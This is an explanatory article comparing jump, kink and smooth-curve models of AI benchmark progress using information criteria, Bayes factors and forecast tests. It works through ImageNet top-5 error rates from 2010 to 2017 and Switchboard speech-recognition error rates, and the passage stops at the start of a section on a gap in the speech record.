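# Jump, kink or smooth acceleration: comparing models of AI benchmark histories

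## The competing shapes and the three ways of comparing them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems, such as photographs to label or mathematics problems to solve. A benchmark's history lists those scores by date. Analysts usually work with the frontier record, which keeps only the results that beat every earlier result on the same measure. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows AI progress, uses this rule under the name "SOTA on release" (SOTA is short for state of the art). Progress in the frontier record can appear to speed up just because developers release models more often, so Epoch AI also repeated its analysis on daily values interpolated between records.

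When results on a benchmark start to improve faster, people disagree about the shape of the change. It may be a jump, a one-time rise in level after which progress continues at the old pace, or a kink, a lasting change of pace. It may also be both at once, or a smooth acceleration with no particular date at which the pace changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes a kink in Epoch's own capability index in April 2024, while the 2026 study found both a jump and a steeper slope for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

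The choice of shape matters mostly for forecasts, as an invented example shows. Suppose a test is marked out of 100 and the record stands at 20, 24, 26, 35 and 40 in years 0 to 4. The rise from 26 to 35 is unusually large. If it was a jump, the best-fitting line gains 3.4 points a year, with 5.7 extra points added once, so every later milestone arrives about 1.7 years earlier than it would have without the jump. If it was a kink, the pace went from 3.3 to 6.9 points a year, and the gap between the new trend and the old one widens each year. A score of 80 arrives in year 16 under the jump and before the end of year 10 under the kink.

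### The shapes as equations

The division into changes of level, changes of slope and changes of both comes from economics. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, asked whether shocks to an economy have permanent effects or fade as it returns to a stable trend. Earlier tests had pointed to permanent effects in almost all cases. Perron showed that a single break in the trend can mislead those tests, and then allowed for one break, either a sudden drop in level at the 1929 crash or, for postwar American output, a change of slope at the 1973 oil shock. After Perron allowed for the 1929 break, 11 of the 14 series in a standard data set no longer supported the view that shocks are permanent. Carrion-i-Silvestre, Kim and Perron (2007), in *GLS-based unit root tests with multiple structural breaks*, call the jump a "crash", the kink "changing growth"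 and the jump-and-kink "mixed change".

In the equations below, y is the score, t is the time in years since the first result, a is the level at year 0, and b is the gain per year. T is the break date, and S(t) is a switch that equals 0 up to T and 1 afterwards.

| Shape | Equation | Parameters, break date fixed | Parameters, break date estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | y = a + bt | 3 | no break date |
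| Jump | y = a + bt + d·S(t) | 4 | 5 |
| Kink | y = a + bt + c·max(0, t − T) | 4 | 5 |
| Jump-and-kink | y = a + bt + d·S(t) + c·max(0, t − T) | 5 | 6 |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + qt² | 4 | no break date |
| Exponential | y = a + k·exp(gt) | 4 | no break date |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + k/(H − t) | 4 | no break date |
| Logistic | y = L/(1 + exp(−g(t − m))) | 4 | no break date |

The jump has size d, and the slope changes by c. The expression max(0, t − T) is zero until the break date T and then equals the number of years since that date. In the smooth curves, q sets the curvature, k the scale and g the growth rate. H is the date at which the hyperbolic curve goes to infinity. L is the ceiling of the logistic curve, and m is the date at which it reaches half that ceiling. Each parameter count also includes the variance of the noise, which is the average squared distance of the results from the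 curve and doesn't appear in the equations.

Several of these shapes contain others. Setting d to zero turns the jump into the line, and setting c to zero does the same for the kink. The jump-and-kink contains the jump, the kink and the line. The quadratic contains the line too, and the exponential comes as close to a line as one likes when g is small. Far below its ceiling, a logistic curve is practically an exponential. But the jump and the kink do not contain each other, and neither contains the quadratic. (The scale matters as well: an exponential with a equal to zero becomes a straight line once the scores are in logarithms.)

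A kink can be rounded gradually until it becomes a smooth curve. Statisticians call a sharp kink a broken stick and a kink with a rounded corner a bent cable. The bent cable replaces max(0, t − T) with a piece of parabola, (t − T + w)²/(4w), for all dates within w years of T, and keeps the straight lines on either side. *Therapeutic hypothermia* (2012) notes that the broken stick is a special case of the bent cable. It is the case where w is zero. If w is so large that the bend covers the whole record, the fitted curve is exactly a quadratic. *A family of smooth piecewise-linear models with probabilistic interpretations* (2020) brings seven rounded forms from the literature into one framework.

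Real data can fall anywhere along this path, even within one experiment. *Understanding thermoregulatory transitions during haemorrhage by piecewise regression* (2010) fitted both forms to the body temperatures of individual rats. In one rat, the estimated width of the bend was zero, so the two fits coincided. In others, the rounded corner followed the measurements more closely. Whether data show a kink or a smooth curve therefore depends partly on how long the change took compared with the spacing of the results.

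Fitting means choosing the parameters that make the residual sum of squares (RSS) as small as possible. To get it, take the distance from each result to the curve, square it, and add up. For the five invented results, with the break date set at year 2, this gives:

| Shape | RSS | AIC | BIC | Forecast for year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 11.90 | 10.3 | 9.2 | 70 |
| Jump | 2.27 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 60 |
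| Kink | 2.97 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 82 |
| Jump-and-kink | 0.67 | −0.1 | −2.0 | 70 |
| Quadratic | 6.11 | 9.0 | 7.4 | 110 |

The jump and the kink fit almost equally well, but their forecasts for year 10 differ by 22 points. The quadratic's forecast is above 100, which is impossible on a test marked out of 100. Such forecasts are the usual reason for trying a logistic curve on scores with a ceiling. A bent cable centred on year 2 has an RSS of 2.97 with no rounding, 5.09 when the bend extends one year to either side, and 6.11, the same as the quadratic, when it extends two.

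### Information criteria

RSS alone cannot settle the matter. The jump-and-kink contains the jump and the kink, so it can never fit worse than either of them, whatever actually happened. Information criteria deal with this by adding a penalty for each parameter. In the notation of Burnham and Anderson (2004), in *Multimodel Inference*, with n results, K parameters and ln for the natural logarithm, the three common ones are:

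AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2K

AICc = AIC + 2K(K + 1)/(n − K − 1)

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + K·ln(n)

AIC (the Akaike information criterion) estimates how much information a fitted model loses when used to approximate reality, relative to the other candidates. AICc is AIC with a correction for small samples. BIC (the Bayesian information criterion) comes from an approximation to the probability of the data under each model. Lower is better for all three. For the jump in the example, AIC is 5·ln(2.27/5) + 2·4, or −4.0 + 8 = 4.0.

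Only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. A difference of D points corresponds to an evidence ratio of exp(D/2), so the better model is about 2.7 times as well supported at 2 points, 12 times at 5 points, and 148 times at 10 points. Burnham and Anderson suggest as a rule of thumb that a model within 2 points of the best has substantial support, one 4 to 7 points behind has considerably less, and one more than 10 points behind has essentially none. Their later review, *AIC model selection and multimodel inference in behavioral ecology* (Burnham, Anderson and Huyvaert, 2010), treats models as implausible only beyond about 14 points. By either standard, the 1.4-point difference between the jump and the kink in the example is very weak evidence, a ratio of about 2 to 1.

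The jump-and-kink leads the table by 4 points on AIC, but it shouldn't, because only two results lie after the break and a line with its own level and slope passes through any two points exactly. Its low RSS is therefore not evidence about progress. AICc corrects AIC for small samples, but it can't be used here because, with five results, the correction's denominator is zero for a model with four parameters and the correction is negative for a model with five. Burnham and Anderson recommend AICc unless there are more than about 40 results per parameter, which would be 160 results for a plain jump or kink. At 20 results, the correction adds 1.5 points to the line and 2.7 to the jump or the kink, so a break must improve AIC by a little over a point more to beat the line.

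BIC is stricter than AIC only for series of at least eight results. Its penalty per parameter is ln(n), where n is the number of results, so it is 1.6 at five results, compared with AIC's fixed penalty of 2. On longer series, AIC's lighter penalty can lead it to find more breaks than BIC. According to *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* (2024), AIC often substantially overestimates the number of changes in practice.

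The break date needs more care than the other parameters. The table above treats year 2 as known in advance, for example because a new kind of system came out then. An analyst who instead puts the break where the series rises steeply has estimated the date from the data, even if only by eye. Carrion-i-Silvestre and colleagues make the same point about Perron's original tests, which are valid only if the analyst picks the date independently of the data.

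The ordinary AIC adds a penalty of 2 for each estimated parameter, including the date of a kink or jump. Nakajima and Ninomiya (2025), in *Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models*, derived the penalty for the date from first principles and found that it should be 2 for a kink but 6 for a jump. The two lines meet at a kink, so with enough data the estimated date behaves like any other coefficient. At a jump, moving the date past a single result changes the fit abruptly, so the search can settle on the date where noise improves the fit most, which makes the fit look better than it should.

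In the example, year 2 is also the best-fitting date for both shapes, so the RSS does not change. A penalty of 2 for each date gives the jump a score of 6.0 and the kink 7.4. Raising the penalty for the jump's date to 6 gives the jump a score of 10.0, which puts it behind the kink. Nakajima and Ninomiya derived their penalty for large samples and for breaks where the slope may change along with the level, so nobody should take the new ranking, based on five data points, seriously. But it does show that the penalty for one parameter can outweigh the difference in fit between the two shapes.

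### Posteriors and Bayes factors

The Bayesian approach starts with a prior, the probability one gives each shape before seeing the data, and updates it to a posterior. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, write the update as posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds. The Bayes factor is the probability of the observed data under one model divided by their probability under the other. Each of those probabilities is an average over all the parameter values the model allows, weighted by how plausible each value was beforehand. This averaging penalizes complexity because a flexible model spreads its probability over many data sets that did not occur, leaving less for the one that did.

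A difference in BIC is roughly twice the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor. Kass and Raftery describe a difference of 0 to 2 as not worth more than a bare mention, 2 to 6 as positive evidence, 6 to 10 as strong and anything above 10 as very strong. The jump and the kink in the example differ by 1.4, which is a Bayes factor of about 2 in favor of the jump. Someone who had thought a kink three times as likely as a jump would still think it 1.5 times as likely after seeing this evidence. The approximation is also unreliable on short records. For a related, more accurate approximation, Kass and Raftery consider fewer than five observations per parameter worrisome and more than twenty comfortable.

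One of Kass and Raftery's worked examples is very close to the benchmark problem. It concerns whether the frequency of dangerous ozone levels in Houston stayed constant, fell gradually or fell abruptly between 1974 and 1986. Neither the gradual nor the abrupt model is a special case of the other, and Kass and Raftery knew of no classical test that could compare them, but the Bayes factor is fairly simple to calculate.

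The same machinery gives a posterior over break dates. In the five-point series a jump has the same effect anywhere between two neighbouring results, so there are four possible dates. Give them equal prior probability, and use flat priors for a, b, d and the logarithm of the noise. The posterior is then:

| Jump falls between | RSS | Size of jump | Posterior probability | Forecast for year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
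| Years 0 and 1 | 8.30 | −3.0 | 13% | 74 |
| Years 1 and 2 | 6.27 | −4.3 | 20% | 78 |
| Years 2 and 3 | 2.27 | +5.7 | 56% | 60 |
| Years 3 and 4 | 10.30 | +2.0 | 11% | 68 |

Picking the best date treats it as certain and gives a jump of 5.7 points and a forecast of 60. Averaging over all the dates gives a jump of 2.1 points and a forecast of 66, because 44 percent of the probability lies on other dates, including a third of the total on dates where the level would have had to drop. These results depend heavily on the prior. Ruling out drops from the start raises the best date's share of the probability from 56 to about 80 percent.

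Western and Kleykamp (2004), in *A Bayesian Change Point Model for Historical Time Series Analysis*, used this kind of averaging on wage growth in 18 countries, so their coefficient estimates reflect the uncertainty about when the change happened. That uncertainty can be large even in favourable conditions. *Detection of trend changes in time series using Bayesian inference* (2011) tested its method on an artificial series with one true break, at time 40. The estimate was 40.5, with a 95 percent interval from 35.7 to 45.9.

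We can average over shapes as well as dates, and Burnham and colleagues recommend this over relying on the single best model. Weighting the jump and the kink 2 to 1 gives a forecast of 67 for year 10. This is a sensible forecast if guessing too high is as bad as guessing too low. However, neither shape predicts 67, so the two separate forecasts belong next to it.

### Prediction of later data

Out-of-sample prediction is the most direct of the three methods. The analyst fits each shape to the early part of the record, forecasts the rest, and measures the errors. Extra parameters need no explicit penalty, because a model that fits noise in the early data will usually forecast badly.

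When fitted to the first four results of the example, with the break again at year 2, the line and the jump both forecast 38 for year 4, the kink forecasts 43.7 and the quadratic 44.3. The true value is 40, so the line and the jump forecast best, although the line is last in the table on AIC and BIC. The jump-and-kink gives no forecast because one result after the break cannot determine both a new level and a new slope. The kink's forecast gets much worse if its date is left open, because every date from year 2 up to year 3 fits the first four results equally well, and the forecast for year 4 rises from 43.7 without limit as the date approaches 3.

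A single forecast is weak evidence for choosing between models, so analysts repeat the test. In what Epoch AI calls expanding-window cross-validation, they fit the curves to a minimum stretch of data, score them on later results, then add one result to the window and repeat. The score is the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared miss. When the window ends before a break, even the correct break model can do no better than a line, because the data contain no sign of the break. Analysts can tell a jump from a kink only in rounds whose window ends after the break, and there are few of these when the break is recent.

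Expanding-window validation is similar to the Bayesian method. Kass and Raftery show that the logarithm of a Bayes factor equals the difference between two models' forecasting scores. Each model predicts every result, including the first, from the ones before it, and its score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the actual results. The Bayes factor therefore counts the earliest forecasts, which depend almost entirely on the prior, whereas expanding-window validation starts scoring only once there is enough data to fit a curve.

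## ImageNet error rates, 2010 to 2017

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. From 2010 to 2017 researchers ran a yearly contest on part of it. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the rules. Each team trained a program on about 1.2 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels, and then ran it on 100,000 new photographs (150,000 in the first year) whose labels the organisers kept back. The organisers allowed five guesses per photograph because a photograph may show several objects but has only one label. A program's top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of its five guesses matches the label.

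The winners of 2010 and 2011 fed hand-designed descriptions of small image patches into a fairly simple classifier. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a neural network with 60 million parameters that learned from the raw pixels. It trained for about a week on two graphics processors, according to the organisers' results page, ImageNet (2012). Its error rate was 16.4 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up, which used the older approach. A second AlexNet entry, trained on extra photographs, reached 15.3 percent. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, credits the network with starting today's prevailing approach to AI. Most teams in the 2013 contest used networks of the same kind, and by 2014 almost all did.

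*Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) lists the winning error for all eight years. The table uses more precise figures where the organisers or the winners published them, such as the 2.251 percent reported for 2017 in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017).

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error (%) | Fall in points | Fall in percent | Photographs per mistake |
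|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2 | | | 3.5 |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8 | 2.4 | 9 | 3.9 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4 | 9.4 | 36 | 6.1 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7 | 4.7 | 29 | 8.5 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7 | 5.0 | 43 | 14.9 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57 | 3.1 | 47 | 28.0 |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99 | 0.6 | 16 | 33.4 |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25 | 0.7 | 25 | 44.4 |

Every winner beat all earlier ones, so the series shows the best result to date for each year. It stops in 2017 because the organisers retired the classification track, which, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), had essentially done its job. Measurement error is small (Russakovsky and colleagues put AlexNet's error between 16.0 and 16.8 percent with 99.9 percent confidence), so most of the scatter around any fitted curve comes from uneven progress.

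As the methods changed, the number of entries also rose, from 29 in 2012 to 172 in 2016, and more attempts tend to produce a better winner. The organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and another 90 with dog breeds in 2012, after which the classification data stayed the same (ImageNet, 2016; ImageNet, 2017). The new categories cannot explain AlexNet's lead, because the runner-up was tested on the same ones. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) also reports an error of 18.9 percent on the 2010 photographs, against 28.2 percent for that year's winner. But the small improvement from 2010 to 2011, on which much of the analysis depends, compares results from two different tests.

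### Years of progress at once

AI Impacts, a research project that collects cases of abrupt technological progress, asked how many years of ordinary progress AlexNet delivered at once. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines this as the number of years the gain over the previous result would have taken at the average rate of progress up to that result, minus the years that actually passed between the two results.

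Before AlexNet, the winning error had fallen by 2.4 percentage points in one year. AlexNet cut it by another 9.4 points, which would have taken 3.9 years at that rate. It took one year, so AlexNet was 2.9 years ahead of the trend. The same calculation gives 4.1 years with the logarithm of the error and 5.7 years with its reciprocal. These match the rounded figures of 3, 4 and 6 years in AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*.

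None of the three amounts to even ten years of earlier progress, the minimum for what AI Impacts reports as a substantial discontinuity. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten events that each equaled more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure.

The earlier rate is the weak part of the calculation. AI Impacts requires at least two earlier results to measure a discontinuity, and AlexNet had exactly two. AI Impacts called the shape of the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous" and assumed a straight line for simplicity. If the 2011 winner's error rate had been one percentage point higher, AlexNet would have been 6.4 years ahead of trend on the raw scale, and if it had been one point lower, 1.5 years. The measure also depends on how fast the field was already moving. GoogLeNet cut the error rate by a larger proportion in 2014 than AlexNet had in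 2012, but it was less than one year ahead of trend on the logarithmic scale because the trend since 2010 by then included AlexNet.

### One break, three scales

AI Impacts compared AlexNet with the two results before it. The five later results can show whether the level shifted once or the pace changed for good. I calculated the fits below from the eight winning error rates. The jump and the kink are both set at the 2011 contest, so AlexNet is the first result after the break. The last column gives the best fit when the kink can fall on any contest from 2011 to 2016.

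| Scale | Line, RSS | Jump after 2011, RSS | Kink at 2011, RSS | Best kink, RSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in percent | 62.6 | 17.7 | 56.6 | 10.0 (2014, slower) |
| Natural log of error | 0.145 | 0.143 | 0.092 | 0.092 (2011, faster) |
| Photographs per mistake | 161 | 65 | 82 | 12.0 (2013, faster) |

RSS can only be compared within a row, because its units differ between the two scales. On raw error, the jump fits far better than either the line or the kink at 2011. It is a drop of 8.4 points on top of a steady fall of 2.8 points a year. On log error, the jump adds almost nothing to the fit, and the kink has the lowest RSS of the three. The data and the break date are the same in both rows, so the best-fitting model changes from a jump to a kink only because of the scale.

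AlexNet lowered the error rate by 9.4 percentage points, the largest fall in the record and almost twice the next largest. On the logarithmic scale, where a step down is a proportional cut, its cut of 36 percent was close to the average of 33 percent a year, and the winners of 2014 and 2015 both made larger cuts. A jump must stand out from the trend both before and after it. AlexNet doesn't on log error, where the best-fitting jump in 2012 goes slightly the wrong way, raising the error by 7 percent. The slow year before AlexNet does stand out. On photographs per mistake, the scale on which AI Impacts' measure was largest, the best-fitting jump in 2012 also goes the wrong way.

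If the break can fall in any year, the best kink on raw error is a slowdown in 2014, from 5.9 points a year to 1.4, and it fits better than the AlexNet jump. The best jump on log error is between 2013 and 2014, when the error falls by about 32 percent beyond the trend. Its RSS of 0.076 is lower than that of the 2011 kink. So ImageNet shows a jump on raw error and a kink on log error only if the analyst fixes the break at AlexNet in advance.

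### Which scale to use

AI Impacts preferred the logarithm or the reciprocal to raw error, because cutting an error from 50 percent to 49 is probably easier than cutting it from 2 percent to 1. Another reason is that an error rate can't go below zero. The straight line on raw error is at −1.9 percent in 2017, the jump falls below zero in 2018, and the 2014 kink does so by 2019. A quadratic on raw error fits well, with an RSS of 14.3, but it reaches its lowest point in 2017 and then predicts that the error will rise to 5.8 percent by 2020.

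A logistic curve for accuracy, with its ceiling at 100 percent, stays between 0 and 100 percent. It becomes a straight line when plotted as the logarithm of the odds, ln((100 − error)/error), where the odds are the number of photographs the winner got right for each one it got wrong. In a straight-line fit on that scale, the odds grow by about 56 percent a year and accuracy would have passed 50 percent in early 2008, so the whole contest falls on the upper half of the curve, where each year adds fewer points of accuracy than the one before. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) notes that accuracy rose more slowly after 2015, the year programs passed the best trained human annotator, who had an error of 5.1 percent. A logistic curve would also slow near its ceiling, without any break in the trend.

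AIC can compare the scales themselves once the scores are converted. Taking logarithms squeezes the numbers together, which makes every gap between model and data look smaller. The conversion corrects for this by adding twice the sum of the natural logarithms of the eight errors, 33.9 points, to the score on log error. The equivalent conversion adds 31.7 points on the log-odds scale and subtracts 6.0 on the photographs-per-mistake scale.

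| Fit | Parameters | AIC after conversion | AICc after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, raw error | 3 | 22.5 | 28.5 |
| Jump after 2011, raw error | 4 | 14.4 | 27.7 |
| Quadratic, raw error | 4 | 12.7 | 26.0 |
| Line, photographs per mistake | 3 | 24.1 | 30.1 |
| Line, log error | 3 | 7.8 | 13.8 |
| Line, log odds (logistic) | 3 | 6.7 | 12.7 |

A straight line on log error, with no break, has an AIC 6.6 points lower than the AlexNet jump on raw error, an evidence ratio of about 27. Part of that advantage comes from the noise assumptions rather than the shape of the curve. A fit on raw error treats a one-point miss as equally likely when the error is 28 percent and when it is 2 percent, which is implausible. When fitted to raw error like the jump, the logistic curve has an RSS of 20.7 and an AIC of 13.6, slightly better than the jump's 14.4. So even on the scale that makes AlexNet look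 most like a jump, a smooth curve with one parameter fewer fits about as well.

The choice between log error and log odds matters much less, because the two are nearly the same when errors are small. They differ mainly in 2010 and 2011, when more than a quarter of the answers were wrong.

Neither scale can be right at very low error rates. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the test photographs and found 5 wrong labels, about 0.3 percent. By 2017 such mistakes could account for about a seventh of the winning entry's error, and a logarithmic scale magnifies changes near that 0.3 percent floor. Raw error is still the right measure for someone who has to pay for each mistake, but the value of a gain is a separate question from which scale makes the trend straight.

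### Why AIC and AICc disagree

On log error, the remaining question is whether the kink at 2011 is worth its extra parameter. The two criteria give opposite answers.

| | Line | Kink, date fixed | Kink, date estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (K) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 8·ln(RSS/8) | −32.1 | −35.7 | −35.7 |
| Penalty, 2K | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| AIC | −26.1 | −27.7 | −25.7 |
| Correction, 2K(K + 1)/(8 − K − 1) | 6.0 | 13.3 | 30.0 |
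| AICc | −20.1 | −14.4 | 4.3 |

With its date fixed, the kink improves the first term of AIC by 3.7 points but has a 2-point penalty for its extra parameter, so it leads the line by 1.7. The small-sample correction adds 24/4 = 6 points to the line's AIC and 40/3 = 13.3 to the kink's, which puts the kink 5.7 points behind.

The correction is so large because there are only eight results. Any added coefficient fits some of the noise, even if it describes nothing real. This lowers the RSS, so the noise looks smaller than it is and the model seems to fit better than it would fit new data. AIC's penalty of 2 per parameter is enough when there are many results for each parameter. Here there are only two, and Burnham and Anderson recommend AICc when there are fewer than 40.

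The kink model's added coefficient just fits the 2010 result. No other result comes before the kink, so the first segment can always pass through the 2010 result exactly, and the model's RSS of 0.092 is the RSS of a straight line through the other seven. The only evidence for the kink is therefore that the 2010 winner did better than the later trend would suggest, in a contest where almost a third of the categories were different. On the log-odds scale, where the 2010 result is less unusual, the kink model leads on AIC by only 0.04 points.

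An analyst who chose 2011 after looking at the data should also count the date as a parameter. The line then leads the kink by 0.3 points on AIC and by 24 on AICc. The AICc figure is only a rough guide, because the correction assumes ordinary coefficients and doesn't account for a break date. On BIC, the kink leads by 1.6 points if the date is fixed and trails by 0.5 if it is estimated.

### A posterior over break dates

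We can average over the possible kink dates instead of choosing one. Suppose the log error has exactly one kink, at one of the six contests from 2011 to 2016, each equally likely beforehand. A rough posterior weights each date by RSS^(−n/2), where n is the number of results. Here n is eight, so the weight is RSS^(−4).

| Kink at | RSS | Yearly fall in error before | Yearly fall after | Posterior probability |
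|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 0.092 | 12% | 35% | 44% |
| 2012 | 0.117 | 26% | 35% | 16% |
| 2013 | 0.133 | 30% | 35% | 10% |
| 2014 | 0.145 | 33% | 33% | 7% |
| 2015 | 0.129 | 34% | 28% | 11% |
| 2016 | 0.130 | 34% | 22% | 11% |

The approximation uses only the best-fitting segments for each date, while a full calculation averages over all possible levels and slopes. With flat priors, as in the five-point example, the full calculation gives 43, 14, 8, 6, 11 and 18 percent. It mainly raises the probability for 2016 and lowers the probabilities for the middle dates.

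The most likely date for the kink is 2011, the year before AlexNet, but it has less than half of the probability. Nearly a quarter falls on 2015 and 2016, where the kink would be a slowdown, and a kink in 2014 would leave the pace unchanged. So even if there was exactly one kink, the probability that it was an acceleration is only about 70 percent.

Dividing the same weights by the plain line's weight gives 6.3, 2.3, 1.4, 1.0, 1.6 and 1.6 for the six dates, an average of 2.4. The kink has one more coefficient than the line, the change of slope, so the approximation behind BIC divides this average by √n, or 2.8 here. The resulting Bayes factor is 0.84, very slightly in favour of the line. If the line and the kink were equally likely beforehand, the kink now has a probability of 46 percent. An analyst who had fixed the date at 2011 in advance would not have averaged over dates, and would have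 found a factor of 2.2 in favour of the kink.

On log error, the jump model has a Bayes factor of 1.6 over the straight line, averaged over the seven gaps between contests where the jump could fall. A jump at the 2014 contest provides the largest share of that support, a little under half, and a jump at AlexNet's contest provides very little. If the three models start with equal probabilities, the line ends at 29 percent, the kink at 25 percent and the jump at 46 percent. On Kass and Raftery's scale, all of these differences are "not worth more than a bare mention".

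### What forecasters would have got right

An analyst at the end of 2014 had five results. Fitting each shape to them, with any break at 2011, gives these forecasts of the winning error in percent:

| Fit to 2010–2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump, raw error | 2.9 | −1.5 | −5.8 |
| Line, log error | 5.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Line, log odds (logistic) | 4.9 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Kink, log error | 4.5 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
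| Actual result | 3.57 | 2.99 | 2.25 |

The jump on raw error comes closest for 2015 but predicts impossible errors from 2016 on. Of the other three models, the kink has the smallest average miss in proportional terms, and the line has the largest. Adding the very good 2015 result to the data reverses this order. The line then forecasts errors of 2.8 and 1.8 percent for the last two contests, and the kink forecasts 2.4 and 1.5 percent. Both sets of forecasts are too low, but the kink's are further off. With so few results, the ranking depends on the last year included in the fit.

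After all eight contests, the choice between the line and the kink hardly matters for forecasting either. The line on log error predicts an error of 0.62 percent for 2020, and the kink predicts 0.54 percent. The forecasts are close because seven of the eight results lie on the kink's second segment, which has almost the same slope as the line.

In late 2012, with only three results, a jump and a kink both fit log error perfectly but led to very different forecasts. If AlexNet was a one-off jump, the error would keep falling by 9 percent a year, as it had from 2010 to 2011, and reach 10.5 percent in 2017. If AlexNet was a kink that set a new pace, the error would fall by 36 percent a year and reach 1.7 percent. The 2017 winner had an error of 2.25 percent, much closer to the kink forecast.

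That result is good evidence that AlexNet's rate of improvement lasted at least five years, but weaker evidence that the rate was new. A forecaster who assumed that errors had been falling by a third every year since before 2010, and that 2011 was a bad year, would have made nearly the same forecast as one who assumed a kink. Separating those two views requires a record with many results from before 2012, such as the one for speech recognition.

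## Speech recognition error rates, 1990s to 2017

Switchboard is a collection of recorded telephone calls in which pairs of American strangers discuss an assigned topic. Since the early 1990s, researchers have used it to test programs that turn speech into text. The usual score is the word error rate, which is the number of words a program gets wrong, misses or adds, divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. In a contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2000), Cambridge University's program got 15.2 percent of the words wrong, missed 7.7 percent and added 2.5 percent, for an error rate of 25.4 percent. Half of that test came from CallHome, a harder set of calls between friends and relatives. On the Switchboard half, Cambridge's error rate was 19.3 percent.

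*Automatic Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech* (Hain, Woodland and colleagues, 2003) gives an error rate of about 78 percent for the first published result, from 1993. According to ISIP, a speech research group at Mississippi State University, the best system had an error rate of 43 percent in April 1995 and 35.1 percent in autumn 1997.

These early figures come from different test recordings, and the choice of recordings can affect the error rate more than years of progress. The 2002 Cambridge system built by Hain and colleagues had an error rate of 16.4 percent on calls from the original Switchboard collection, 29.2 percent on the later Switchboard-2 (the kind used in 1997) and 27.4 percent on mobile phone calls. A record that switched from Switchboard-2 to the original would show a 44 percent drop in error without any progress, a larger drop than AlexNet's 36 percent on ImageNet.

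The table therefore covers only one test, the Switchboard half of the 2000 contest, which has 40 speakers and about 21,400 words. Most of the table's figures come from *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) and the later papers by IBM and Microsoft.

| Date | System | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2000 | Cambridge | 19.3 |
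| April 2002 | Cambridge | 16.4 |
| 2013 | Vesely and colleagues | 12.6 |
| 2014 | IBM | 10.4 |
| May 2015 | IBM | 8.0 |
| 2016 | IBM | 6.6 |
| October 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8 |
| March 2017 | IBM | 5.5 |

The training data changed while the test stayed the same. Cambridge trained on 265 hours of speech in 2000 and 282 in 2002. The 2013 and 2014 systems were also trained on Switchboard recordings alone, while IBM used 1,975 hours in 2015. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, measured the effect of more data at Microsoft. One of their networks had an error rate of 7.7 percent when trained on 300 hours of speech and 6.6 percent when trained on 2,000, a relative reduction of 14 percent. More data could therefore account for over half of IBM's 23 percent improvement between 2014 and 2015, but not for the whole trend.

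The claim that machines had matched people also comes from Xiong and colleagues' paper. Professional transcribers had an error rate of 5.9 percent on the same calls, so Microsoft's system was ahead by about 21 words. Saon, Kurata and colleagues disputed this five months later in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017). Their best transcriber had an error rate of 5.1 percent, against 5.5 for IBM's system. They also pointed out that 36 of the 40 test speakers appear in the training recordings, which could lower the machines' error rates. Stolcke and Droppo checked this at Microsoft in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017). Their system did worse on the four new speakers, at 7.5 percent against 5.9, but human transcribers did worse on them by almost the same amount, so those four people are probably just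 harder to understand.

### The first deep networks

Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*, a popular account of these years, describes a jump. It says that "something weird happened" in 2012 or 2013, when deep learning far exceeded the apparent ceiling of older techniques in image recognition, and that speech recognition followed.

The first big speech result came slightly earlier. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) replaced the older statistical model of speech sounds with a deep network. This cut the error rate by a third, from 27.4 to 18.5 percent, on part of a 2003 test, a reduction nearly as large as AlexNet's.

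But 18.5 percent was probably not a record. Both of Seide and colleagues' systems made a single pass through the recording and did not adapt to the speaker, while the best systems of the time made several passes and adapted to each voice along the way. *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* (Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2006) describes a 2004 system whose error rate on the full 2003 test fell from 28.0 percent after the first pass to 16.1 percent at the end. The deep network was a large improvement in one component, but it took several more years to produce a large improvement in the record.

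### What a gap does to the choice between a jump and a kink

The table has no result between April 2002 and 2013, when deep networks arrived. This gap limits what any fit can show about the change.

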